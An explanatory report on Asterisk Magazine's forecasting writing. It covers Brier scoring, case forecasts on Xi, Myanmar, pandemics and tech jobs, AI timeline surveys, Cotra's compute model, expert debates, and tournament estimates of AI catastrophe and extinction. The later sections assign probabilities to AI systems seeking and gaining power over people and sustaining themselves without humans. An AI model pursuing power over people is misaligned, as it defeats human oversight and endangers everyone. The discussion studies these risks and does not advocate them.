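# Asterisk Magazine on forecasting, superforecasters and expert disagreement about AI risk

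## The magazine and its advice on how to forecast

Asterisk is a quarterly magazine of long essays, run from the San Francisco Bay Area and close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Clara Collier, the editor in chief, announced it in May 2022 and published the first issue that November; Angela Chen is now managing editor. The publisher is a nonprofit called Obelus, and Asterisk lists its income as donations, subscriptions and a grant from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly known as Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy reports that it gave $730,000 for the launch and, in *Obelus — Asterisk* (2024), a further $1,134,769 in May 2024. Both grants came from its programme for building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. Forecasting was part of the plan from the start. *Introducing Asterisk* (Collier,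 2022) gave, as an example of what the magazine might run, a superforecaster explaining in detail the reasoning behind a prediction. *Risk-Adjusted Return*, a 2026 Asterisk editorial, points out that the magazine's name contains the word "risk" and recalls that the first editorial described life as "getting stranger and harder to predict by the minute."

The magazine's most direct advice on method is Molly Hickman's March 2024 essay, *How Not To Predict The Future*. Hickman writes from inside the field, as an analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and a member of Samotsvety, a small forecasting group. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose studies take up much of the essay's historical account, co-founded FRI.

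### Experts, superforecasters and how to score them

Hickman's history starts in the 1960s with Sherman Kent of the CIA. Kent noticed that intelligence reports were full of phrases like "highly likely" and asked 23 NATO analysts to turn such phrases into numbers. "Probable" meant a 30% chance to one analyst and 80% to another. Kent wanted the agencies to agree on a few fixed expressions of odds, but they mostly ignored him.

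Tetlock ran his first forecasting tournament in 1984, and over the next two decades asked government officials, journalists, academics and well-informed laypeople for numerical probabilities of specific events. The results appeared in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Hickman's summary is that experts make terrible forecasters. Later the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research arm of the US intelligence agencies, set up a tournament called the ACE Program. Tetlock's team won the first two years so easily that IARPA cancelled the rest. Participants who finished in the top 2% earned the title of superforecaster. Hickman says they stand out for "active open-mindedness", an idea Tetlock took from the psychologist Jonathan Baron. They look for evidence against their own view and change their minds when they find it.

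Hickman withdraws much of this in a footnote, though the body of the essay reads as if the matter were settled. Tetlock's first study found that experts had a poor record overall, but it did not compare them with superforecasters, who did not yet exist as a group. Other studies did find that the pooled predictions of superforecasters beat those of intelligence analysts, but Hickman reports a dispute over whether the gap reflects the people or the formula used to pool their answers. The remaining claim is that specialists forecast badly in absolute terms, and it is still unclear how much better a skilled generalist would do on the same questions.

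Once forecasters give numbers, others can check them. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the things given a 70% chance come true. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, and a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. The Brier score rewards both calibration and telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over all the questions. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

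Squaring has a useful consequence. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is luck, which nobody can avoid. The second is zero only when f equals p, so forecasters who want a low score do best by saying what they believe.

### Knowing too much, and multiplying too much

Hickman sorts forecasters' mistakes into two kinds: trusting what they already think they know, and trusting a clever model over their own judgment.

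The example of misplaced trust in knowledge is Marc Koehler, a senior vice president at the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc. Koehler had been a US diplomat in Asia and worked on China for years, and he probably knew more about the country than anyone else on the ACE platform. He did badly on the China questions but much better on Africa, where he had never worked, and well enough on everything other than China to reach the top 2%. He says it took "some serious de-biasing work" before his China forecasts caught up. Hickman's explanation is that people with detailed knowledge form a detailed model that becomes fixed, so they are slow to notice when events have proved it wrong.

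That may well be right, and Hickman adds that many superforecasters with a specialism report the same. But the evidence is anecdotal, as the essay says, and includes no scores. Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so if the China questions were harder than the African ones, a forecaster equally skilled in both would still score worse on China. The essay doesn't compare Koehler with other people who answered the same China questions, which would help check this.

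Hickman uses one of her own mistakes as an example of trust in models.

INFER was a forecasting platform that the US government used, and it is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In September 2022 it was asking whether Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party on 31 December. The crowd forecast, which combines everyone's answers into one probability, was 94%, while Hickman's forecast was 72%.

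The 72% came from a decomposition, which means splitting a hard question into parts, giving each part a probability, and combining them. Hickman listed the ways Xi could stop being general secretary (death, a coup, retirement, a change of title and so on), gave each a small probability, and calculated the chance that none of them would happen. Xi stayed. The two forecasts score as follows:

- Hickman: (1 − 0.72)² = 0.0784
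- The crowd: (1 − 0.94)² = 0.0036

Hickman's penalty is about 22 times the crowd's. One result cannot prove that 72% was the worse forecast, since Xi could easily have stayed even if 72% was his true chance, and Hickman grants that nobody should judge a forecaster on a single question. By the formula above, though, 72% was the better forecast only if Xi's true chance of staying was below 83%.

A forecaster who lists in good faith the ways Xi could lose office can still underestimate his chance of staying. Hickman does not print the individual probabilities, but suppose there were ten routes out of office at 3% each. The chance that Xi avoids all ten is 0.97 to the tenth power, or 74%. If each route had a 0.5% chance instead, the answer would be 95%. Hardly anyone can feel the difference between a 3% event and a 0.5% event, but here it accounts for the whole gap between a poor forecast and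 a good one. A longer list also lowers the estimate, and a forecaster with some imagination can always add another route. With 33 routes at 1% each, Xi's chance of staying falls to 72%.

Hickman adds in a footnote that the calculation treated the routes as independent, although Xi could not both retire and be deposed. That flaw doesn't explain the miss, because correcting it lowers Xi's chance of staying from 74% to 70%. The chances of mutually exclusive routes add up, so ten routes at 3% each make 30%. A cruder check would have caught the problem, since a 28% chance of losing office in under four months comes to 63% or more if the same risk continues for a year. A party congress that October justified expecting some extra risk in the window, but hardly that much.

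Open-minded forecasters can overreact to news. Another INFER question was whether Myanmar would hold national elections by the end of 2023. In February 2023, forecasters noticed that the ruling junta had posted new election rules and planned to test voting machines. Some doubled their probabilities, for example from 22% to 45%, and the crowd forecast rose from 35% on 10 February to 58% on 6 March. No further signs of an election followed, and by 11 December the crowd forecast was roughly 0%. With no election, a forecast of 35% scores 0.1225 and a forecast of 58% scores 0.3364, which is worse.

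Going from 35% to 58% makes sense only if the news was about two and a half times as likely with an election coming that year as without one. New rules and machine tests are consistent with an election in 2023, but also with a junta that plans to hold one later or wants to look as if it will. Chinmay Ingalagavi, the Samotsvety member who supplied the example, says it is also easy in the rush to forget how much of the news the last forecast already allowed for, and to get carried along with everyone else.

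Burton (2022), in *Monkeypox*, describes a contrary case from the same platform, a question on whether the World Health Organization would declare a new international health emergency between August 2021 and July 2022. The crowd's forecast never rose above 46% and was last near 30%, but the WHO declared one about a week before the deadline. So "update less" is no safer a rule than "update more", and Hickman doesn't offer it as a rule.

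The essay recommends building several decompositions, averaging them with more weight on the ones that make sense, and then listening to the feeling that the answer is too high or too low. Decompositions can disagree badly (two of them gave Hickman 16.1% and 1.7% for an existential catastrophe from AI). The essay also warns against preconceptions, which is in some tension with its closing advice to trust a gut feeling. Hickman answers that practice makes intuitions more reliable. That seems fair for questions that resolve in months, where a forecaster finds out quickly and often which feelings to trust.

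### The forecasts Asterisk has printed

The magazine has also published forecasters' own numbers, along with how they reached them, under the regular label "forecast". These pieces give some idea of how well the method works in practice.

Juan Cambeiro's *What Comes After COVID*, published in March 2023, is the most explicit about probability. It gives a 19% chance that a pandemic from a novel pathogen will begin between 2023 and 2032 and kill more than 20 million people, counting excess deaths within about three years. Cambeiro starts with a base rate of about 1.6% a year, or 16% a decade, because two pandemics since 1900 meet the definition, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19. Cambeiro lowers the estimate to 7.5% to account for better sanitation, faster detection and vaccines, better medicine, and measures like masking, then raises it to 12% for laboratory leaks, to 16% for wider access to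 biotechnology, to 18% for contact between people and animals, and to 19% for air travel.

After eight adjustments, the forecast is three percentage points from where it started, and each adjustment is the kind of guess that made the Xi forecast fail. The base rate also depends heavily on the death threshold. On the estimate Cambeiro uses, COVID-19 had caused 20.3 million excess deaths by the end of 2022, barely above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 21 million would halve the base rate. Cambeiro also forecasts what would cause such a pandemic: 47.2% for an influenza virus, 20.8% for a coronavirus, 23% for another known virus family and 9% for anything else. None of these forecasts can be scored yet. Even four years without such a pandemic would be weak evidence, because a steady 19% chance per decade implies about a 92% chance of that happening.

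The forecast about weight-loss drugs is also unresolved. In *How Long Til We're All on Ozempic?*, from Asterisk's *Development* issue, Greg Justice predicts that the supply of GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes Ozempic, will grow from eight million patient-years to enough for about 23 million Americans by 2030. That would cover about 15% of the 147 million with diabetes or obesity, according to a passage quoted by a commenter on the prediction-market page *Affordable weight loss drugs before 2030?*. The investment bank UBS expected nearly 18 million Americans to be taking the drugs by 2029, according to Axios' *The business of weight loss* (2025). Both forecasts could turn out right, since Justice's is for supply by 2030 and UBS's is for use by 2029.

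*Modeling the End of Monkeypox*, in Asterisk's first issue, describes Jared Leibowich's early August 2022 forecast of 100,000 confirmed US cases by 1 January 2023. Cases had grown 11.7-fold in the month to 3 August, to 6,599. Leibowich rounded this growth down to tenfold, which gave 66,000 cases by early September, then lowered the figure to 50,000 by the end of August, guessing that exponential growth would stop around then. Leibowich doubled that to get the year-end total, assuming the outbreak would fall as fast as it rose. The actual count on 31 August was about 19,000, according to Metaculus' *What will be the total number of monkeypox cases*. In September Leibowich cut the year-end forecast to 30,000, a much easier prediction because about 21,500 cases had already been recorded.

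Leibowich blames the mistake on using COVID-19 as a template. The men most at risk belonged to a community with decades of experience of HIV. They changed their behaviour faster than Leibowich had expected and quickly organised to get tests and vaccines. This is partly Hickman's error of trusting a preconception. But Leibowich's lesson is to "spend time with the subject matter", and someone who knew the affected community well might have foreseen the turn in the outbreak. Knowing too little about the people catching monkeypox hurt Leibowich more than knowing a great deal about China hurt Koehler.

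Jonathan Mann's forecast is the one that official statistics can now settle. Mann, in *AI Isn't Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet*, published in June 2023, asked how much US employment in "computer and mathematical occupations" would change between 2023 and 2025, as reported by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The answer was growth of 5.5%, from four parts:

- 4% growth without large language models (LLMs), the technology behind AI chatbots and coding assistants. The long-run trend implied about 5%, and Mann took off a point for interest rates and layoffs.
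- 1% from extra demand in existing firms. A 25% gain in productivity cuts the cost of a unit of code by 20%, which in the long run raises demand for developers by 5%. Mann scaled this down for the share of developers using LLMs by 2025 (55%) and for how far firms would have reorganised around them (35%).
- 3.5% from new LLM-based companies. Mann supposed that they would eventually employ 10% of the tech workforce, as machine learning had come to do, and scaled that by the same 35%.
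- A 3% loss from displaced jobs, by analogy with cash machines and bank tellers.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* gives the baseline as 5,177,400 jobs, and its *Occupational Employment and Wages — May 2025* (2026) gives 5,260,110. Employment therefore grew 1.6%, leaving it about 200,000 jobs short of the forecast. Mann was right that LLMs would not bring a collapse by 2025, but a forecast of no change would have been closer to the actual number. The 4% growth Mann expected without LLMs was already more than occurred, and the largest AI term, the 3.5%, was based on a single analogy. The totals can't show which part of the forecast was wrong, since weak hiring for ordinary economic reasons would look the same as displacement by AI. The survey also pools three years of responses to estimate which occupations firms employ, so it would only partly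 capture a sharp recent shift.

Mann gave no probabilities for the outcome. Some of the inputs have ranges, such as 35% to 75% for adoption by 2025, but the final figure does not. We therefore can't calculate a Brier score or check calibration. A miss of 3.9 points is a bad failure if the forecast meant 5.5% give or take one point, but an ordinary result if it meant give or take five.

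## Predicting when advanced AI will arrive

Official statistics settled Mann's forecast about tech jobs within three years, but nobody can yet score a forecast of when AI will match people at everything. In his Asterisk essay *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tries to date the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI able to do anything humans can do. He examines a survey of AI researchers, the crowd forecast on the website Metaculus, and a model that Ajeya Cotra built at Open Philanthropy. He tests them by checking whether the forecasters were right about smaller advances, whether their answers contradict each other, and how far their dates have moved.

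### Asking AI researchers

Katja Grace, who runs the surveys at the research group AI Impacts, sent out the first in 2016. The 352 people who replied had all published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. Alexander graded their median dates in 2023. He counts six milestones that came earlier than predicted and six that came later, and concludes that the experts got it "just right". Their median date for the history essay was 2023, which is when he thinks AI reached that milestone.

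The even split is questionable. By the dates in Alexander's table, at least seven milestones were late. Two of the six early ones, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video, appear as not yet reached in the table he uses for the next survey. Excluding those two leaves four early and seven late, which would make the 2016 group a little too optimistic. Many of the answers also look like round numbers. Fifteen of the 32 medians are exactly 2026, ten years after the survey, and all six early milestones are among those fifteen.

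Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and about 740 respondents, only 45 of whom had taken part before. This time nine milestones came sooner than the median predicted date and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% interval, meaning respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some of the milestones had been reached before the survey. A program called Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents expected this to happen in 2027.

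The respondents may have assumed that a question about something already done must mean something harder. Alexander checks this against five more milestones, which ChatGPT met when it came out three months after the survey closed. The questions about these were not trick questions when Grace asked them, yet the median forecasts put the milestones between four and ten years away.

His explanation draws on Platt's Law, a joke that transformative AI is always about 30 years off. People with no real model may pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, in which case their predicted dates should move later as time passes. Between 2016 and 2022, a group's dates would slip by six years if it always gave the same number of years, and not at all if it had fixed dates in mind. The median slip across the milestones was three years, halfway between the two. Round numbers were still common in 2022,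 when 16 of the 32 medians were exactly five years away.

The effect of question wording is more damaging. AI Impacts asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In 2016 the median answers were 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations. Alexander thinks most respondents had no settled view and made one up to fit the wording.

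The problem also appeared in a much larger sample. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of occupations only by 2116. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. In *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts sums up the latest survey, from 2024, as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace defends the sampling at length but advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

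By late 2026 it is possible to grade a few milestones that were still open when Alexander wrote.

| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Reached by 2026 |
| Match the best competitors in the Putnam | 2051 | 2027 | Reached by 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | mid-2021 | 2027 | Missed the 2016 date; 2027 still open |

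AI systems can now prove important new theorems, so the 2016 survey's median date for that milestone was about 40 years too late and the 2022 survey's was at least a decade too late. Proving such theorems is harder than the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, so the 2016 median of 2051 for the Putnam was also far too late, while the 2022 median of 2027 was close. The dates for these two milestones moved more between the surveys than any others, by 29 years for theorems and 24 for the Putnam. Alexander reasonably excludes them as outliers when he measures how far dates recede, but they show respondents revising strongly in the right direction. The 2016 respondents expected too much progress on laundry, and Cotra, who is optimistic about robots, still said in 2026 that humanoid ones are "not very useful right now".

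### Asking forecasters

AI researchers don't forecast for a living, so Alexander turns to people who practise forecasting. Metaculus users answer questions on many subjects and earn points for accuracy. The site's crowd forecast gives more weight to users with good records, including superforecasters.

One of its most popular questions is when a single AI will be able to pass the SAT (a US college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and pass a Turing test. The crowd's forecast started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years before dropping below its earlier low around April 2022. The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 barely changed it.

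Commenters mostly credited the 2022 drop to PaLM, a Google language model that used much the same technology as GPT-3 with more computing power. One argued that PaLM's results were predictable but still removed uncertainty by confirming that bigger models keep getting better. That is a fair reason for the forecast to move somewhat, but it doesn't justify the earlier rise. A quiet year is a reason to push the date back slightly, but hardly by 15 years in under two years.

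Metaculus does better on questions that have already resolved. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the Metaculus crowd with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from its past frequency. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives it a (s + 1)/(n + 2) chance in the next one, so an event seen in two of the last eight years gets 30%. The crowd beat the rule by 1.25 points over all questions and by 0.88 on the AI ones. The AI improvement was therefore 70% as large as the overall one, although Alexander calls it "only about half as big". He notes that the difference may only mean that the AI questions were harder. Either way, the crowd's skill at yes-or-no questions that resolve soon is weak evidence that it can predict dates decades away.

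### Calculating from computing power

Cotra's 2020 report tried to replace guesses with a calculation. The starting assumption is that an AI as capable as a human needs about as much computing power as a human brain. From there the model needs estimates of:

- how much computation the brain does, and whether machines need more or less of it for the same intelligence
- how much more computation it takes to train such an AI than to run it
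- how quickly computation gets cheaper, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the amount needed
- how much money people will be willing to spend, given economic growth and rising interest in AI

In Cotra's model, transformative AI arrives when the cost of training it falls to what somebody will pay. She averaged several versions of the model's comparison with the brain and got a median of 2052. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. By Alexander's count, about one and a half of her four reasons were that language models were more impressive than she had expected. The rest were a less demanding definition of "transformative" and corrections to other inputs, such as the price of computing. He had hoped an explicit model would change less with each year's news.

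Alexander returned to the model in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, comparing it with five years of data. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing but had underestimated algorithmic progress. Her main source was a single paper, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra suspected that progress on a harder goal would be slower and assumed about 30% a year. The measured figure at the frontier has been about 200%.

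An error in a growth rate compounds. Cotra's model projected that effective computing power, which counts both hardware and algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. At g-fold growth a year, crossing a gap of N powers of ten takes N/log₁₀(g) years. The gap in the model was around 12 powers of ten, which takes nearly 22 years to cross at 3.6-fold growth and under 12 at 10.7-fold. This calculation omits much of the model, but it shows why one input could matter more than the whole argument about brains.

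John Crox got a similar result from a full recalculation. When he put the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander takes this as an encouraging sign that most of the model's structure was sound. But 2030 is also a forecast, and he supports it by saying it "matches the current vibes", which the model was supposed to improve on. Cotra had acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the part she had researched least. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that the model should have used ranges instead of single values for algorithmic efficiency and the fall in computing prices. Using single values made it overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's typical forecast.

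### Is "10 to 40 years" better than "we don't know"?

Alexander then asks whether he could have replaced the essay with the words "WE DON'T KNOW" in very large letters, and tentatively argues that he couldn't.

He first says that the forecasts contain some information. Metaculus beat a simple rule, and even in the 2022 survey there was a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon experts expected AI to manage a task and how soon it did. The Metaculus result is decent evidence, but the correlation isn't, because with 32 milestones chance alone would often produce one that large.

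He also says that everybody already has a forecast, because anyone who thinks transformative AI is more likely to arrive in 20 years than in 20 seconds or 20 millennia has made one. That is true, but it only shows that very rough forecasts are possible, not that a survey adds anything to them.

Alexander's best argument is that a stated range of dates makes it harder to draw unjustified conclusions from uncertainty. When told that nobody knows when AI will arrive, some people conclude that it can't be soon and others that it must be. People can still shift the range by claiming that the forecasters are biased, but Alexander thinks the forecasters have usually considered their biases for longer than the critic has. So he tells readers to plan for transformative AI in 10 to 40 years, with a wide margin for error either way.

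Counted from 2023, that range is 2033 to 2063. At the time, the Metaculus crowd's median was in the late 2020s or early 2030s for its easier questions, with another one to five years until AI that beats humans at everything. Cotra's median was 2040, and the surveyed researchers' was in the 2050s. The range therefore runs roughly from the earliest median to the latest, which is different from a range likely to contain the answer. Because half the probability lies on each side of a median, the Metaculus users put about half of theirs before the range begins, and the researchers put nearly half of theirs after it ends. If all three methods are weighted equally, around a third of the probability falls outside the range.

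The agreement would count for more if the methods were more independent. The people involved follow the same news and read each other's work, and all three dates had moved earlier by 2022. Forecasters who share information can also share mistakes, and the mistakes found since, on mathematics and algorithmic progress, mostly made AI look further away than it was. According to Astral Codex Ten, by 2026 the live debate ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Nothing has refuted Alexander's range, but its latest third now looks unlikely and its start may be too late. The range was useful for correcting people who thought the question silly, but much less useful for choosing between plans for 2030 and plans for 2045.

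### Arguing it out

Better scorekeeping may not show whether optimists or sceptics are better forecasters. Epoch AI found in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that the median forecast for that year's AI-research benchmarks was mostly accurate, and that people who expected human-level AI soon scored about the same as people who expected it late. Asterisk also uses another approach, in which two people who disagree talk to each other and look for the fact that divides them.

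The earliest of these debates on the pace of AI is about what happens after advanced AI arrives. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, and Tamay Besiroglu, then of MIT and the research group Epoch, debate whether economic growth would become "explosive" if AI could do most or all of the tasks people do now. Explosive growth here means at least ten times the past century's rate for at least ten years. For income per person, that is about 20% a year instead of 2%. Besiroglu puts the probability at 65%, and Clancy puts it at 10% to 20%.

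Besiroglu relies on a standard growth model in which ideas are an input to production. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so doubling workers and machines also yields more ideas and more than doubles output. Growth stayed near 2% because the human population, unlike AI workers, can't multiply quickly.

Clancy replies with a model in which invention requires many different tasks, none of which can be skipped. If machines take over a share f of the tasks and people retrain for the rest, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles the pace, and a tenfold increase requires automating 90%. Meanwhile, innovation gets harder. If machines take over 1% of tasks a year and each remaining task needs 1% more work, growth stays constant, as it did through a century of automation.

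Besiroglu thinks this model is too rigid, since a vast supply of cheap digital workers can partly make up for the tasks they can't do. Both agree that explosive growth most likely requires automation to speed up sharply or become complete, but they disagree about how long it will take to go from automating a few tasks to automating nearly all of them. Besiroglu expects a few decades at most, because computing power grows so fast. (He says it doubled every six months for a decade and rose 100-million-fold, but 20 doublings are only a million-fold increase.) Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", such as clinical trials, building permits, crops that take a season to grow, and audiences who want human performers. Besiroglu's answers, such as running hundreds of experiments in parallel, are plausible, but as Clancy says, they are mostly speculation. The century of steady growth is real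 data, but it comes from a period when no machine could do everything a worker could.

Clancy ends by jokingly proposing that they meet again when GDP per capita has tripled. This would be a decent test, since tripling takes about 55 years at 2% growth and six at 20%. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, by 2025 Besiroglu expected advanced AI no earlier than 2045, but still expected it to cause explosive growth.

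In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, disagree about how well training in the lab transfers to messy work outside it, which is closer to a question that somebody could test. Narayanan argues that AI has to learn most real jobs by doing them inside real organisations, where mistakes have serious consequences and data comes slowly. Cotra thinks that practice on games, code and simulations might carry over, so that a system needs only a little experience of the real job. She fears that companies will use such AI mainly to speed up their own research, leaving the public with little warning.

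Narayanan names several results that would change his mind. One is a system learning a real-world skill, such as planning a wedding, almost entirely in the lab. Another is a general assistant, arriving in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights well enough for people to want to use it. He doesn't think a high price would matter, because prices fall. The assistant test has a deadline but no threshold, so two people could easily disagree about whether a product passed.

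Narayanan then tried the same exercise with a more worried group. *AI 2027* is a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly surpasses human ability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI's effects to spread over decades, as electricity's did. The two camps jointly wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) for Asterisk's online newsletter. It grew out of a two-day workshop where some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

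They agree that AI may soon beat experts on most existing benchmarks but may still fail at booking a flight in 2029, and that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything the best humans can, will probably not arrive before 2029. The three *AI 2027* authors give medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035, somewhat later than the medians they gave when they published the scenario. Both sides also expected that AI would not be making independent scientific discoveries by early 2029, but it already has, at least in mathematics.

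They disagree about whether a company can build strong AGI in the lab, using automated research to overcome the obstacles, or whether doing so will require years of feedback from the outside world. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives within a decade. That evidence would come too late to help anyone prepare, and the group was still working on measures that would distinguish the two futures sooner.

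In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee avoid arguing over what counts as AGI by forecasting a physical milestone, AI self-sufficiency. AI would be self-sufficient if it could maintain and keep expanding its power stations, mines and chip factories after every human had died. Asterisk's editors had seen the two arguing on Twitter and thought the subject needed a longer discussion. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, gives AI less than a 10% chance of reaching the milestone within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he allows a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra, now at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks it will more likely than not happen by 2036. She considers this a late milestone, so her timeline has shortened again since she settled on 2040 for transformative AI.

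Much of the disagreement is about whether today's humanoid robots are limited by their intelligence or their hardware. Cotra suspects intelligence, which is improving fast. Lee points to hands that can't feel or grip as ours do, and even more to durability. A human body works for decades, while a robot that goes back to the factory every week is useless however intelligent it is. He recalls visiting a company whose delivery robots already worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere. Lee also doubts AI would know enough to keep chip factories running, because so much of that knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra answers that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on exactly those jobs. She also sees a possible route through tiny biological machines, which would make the robots unnecessary.

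Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. If general-purpose robotics stagnates, Cotra would push back her date for the robot route. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even ones with poor hands, as a sign that he was wrong. They differ over specialised machines. Lee expects these to do 95% to 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person, so he counts only humanoids as a warning sign. Cotra would count any automation of the supply chain. She most wants to know how many people it currently takes to keep AI running. She guesses tens of millions, and would like somebody to work out the number properly and track how quickly it falls.

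## Superforecasters, AI experts and the risk of extinction

People who agree about when advanced AI will arrive can still disagree widely about whether it will be a disaster. Even one person's estimates can vary with how the question is framed. Samotsvety, Hickman's forecasting group, tried several ways of breaking down the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. Hickman arrived at 16.1% using one breakdown and 1.7% using another.

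The higher figure uses a chain of six steps from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which looks ahead to 2070. Hickman gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened:

- 80% that building sufficiently powerful AI becomes feasible
- 95% that people have incentives to build it
- 80% that safe systems are harder to build than dangerous ones
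- 60% that some of the dangerous ones try to gain power over people
- 55% that some of those succeed
- 80% that the result is an existential catastrophe

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.161

Carlsmith's own answers came to 5%. He differed from Hickman most on the third step, where he put 40%, which alone accounts for a factor of two between their estimates. He later decided that 5% was too low. He had given the first step 65%, which meant he was about 92% confident of a good outcome once such AI existed, and he didn't expect to be that confident when it did. Any long chain of estimates is worth checking the same way, by assuming the early steps have happened and considering whether the remaining risk still looks right.

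The lower figure uses a decomposition by Jonathan Mann, who also made the tech-jobs forecast. Hickman gave a 30.4% chance that AI would have a motive to cause doom, 10% that it would have the means, 60% that it would have the opportunity, and 95% that all three would come together.

0.304 × 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.017

Raising "means" from 10% to 50% raises the answer to 8.7%. The 10% is also hard to reconcile with the other model, whose first five steps multiply to a 20% chance that AI takes power from people. AI can't do that without the means, so if both models cover the same period, "means" should be at least 20%, which gives 3.5%. Multiplying the numbers also assumes that motive, means and opportunity are independent. A very capable AI would probably find more opportunities, and if the three overlapped as much as possible, the original inputs would give 9.5%.

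Eli Lifland, another forecaster, objects that Carlsmith's chain allows only one route to disaster, so blocking any step prevents it. A forecaster could just as easily list the things that must all go right for us to avoid disaster. With six items at 80% each, the first approach gives a 26% chance of catastrophe and the second gives 74%.

Averaging the two models, as Hickman advises, gives 8.9%. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is 5.3%. Her last step, adjusting the result by feel, is harder to defend here than on questions about Xi Jinping or Myanmar, because nobody has had the feedback needed to develop a feel for existential catastrophes.

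### The 2022 tournament

Hickman had also worked on a much larger attempt to forecast such risks, FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which her essay doesn't mention. It ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed FRI's research director about the design. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing what other teams had said. They explained their reasoning at every stage, and FRI gave cash prizes to those whose explanations their teammates found most useful.

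Rewarding accuracy was harder. FRI set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, but a small payment in 2100 would motivate hardly anyone. For the long-range questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts will say. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people who had to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people FRI paid for getting the outcome right, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive. Those questions resolved quickly, so the experiment doesn't establish that the method works for 2100. The tournament's headline figures are also participants' own beliefs, for which they weren't directly rewarded.

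FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. A future in which billions of people live on permanently under AI's control would be neither, although it could be an existential catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense. Hickman's 16.1% and the tournament's extinction forecasts therefore answer different questions. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with FRI, gives these medians:

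| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The relative gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk is smaller for later dates. The experts' estimate is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

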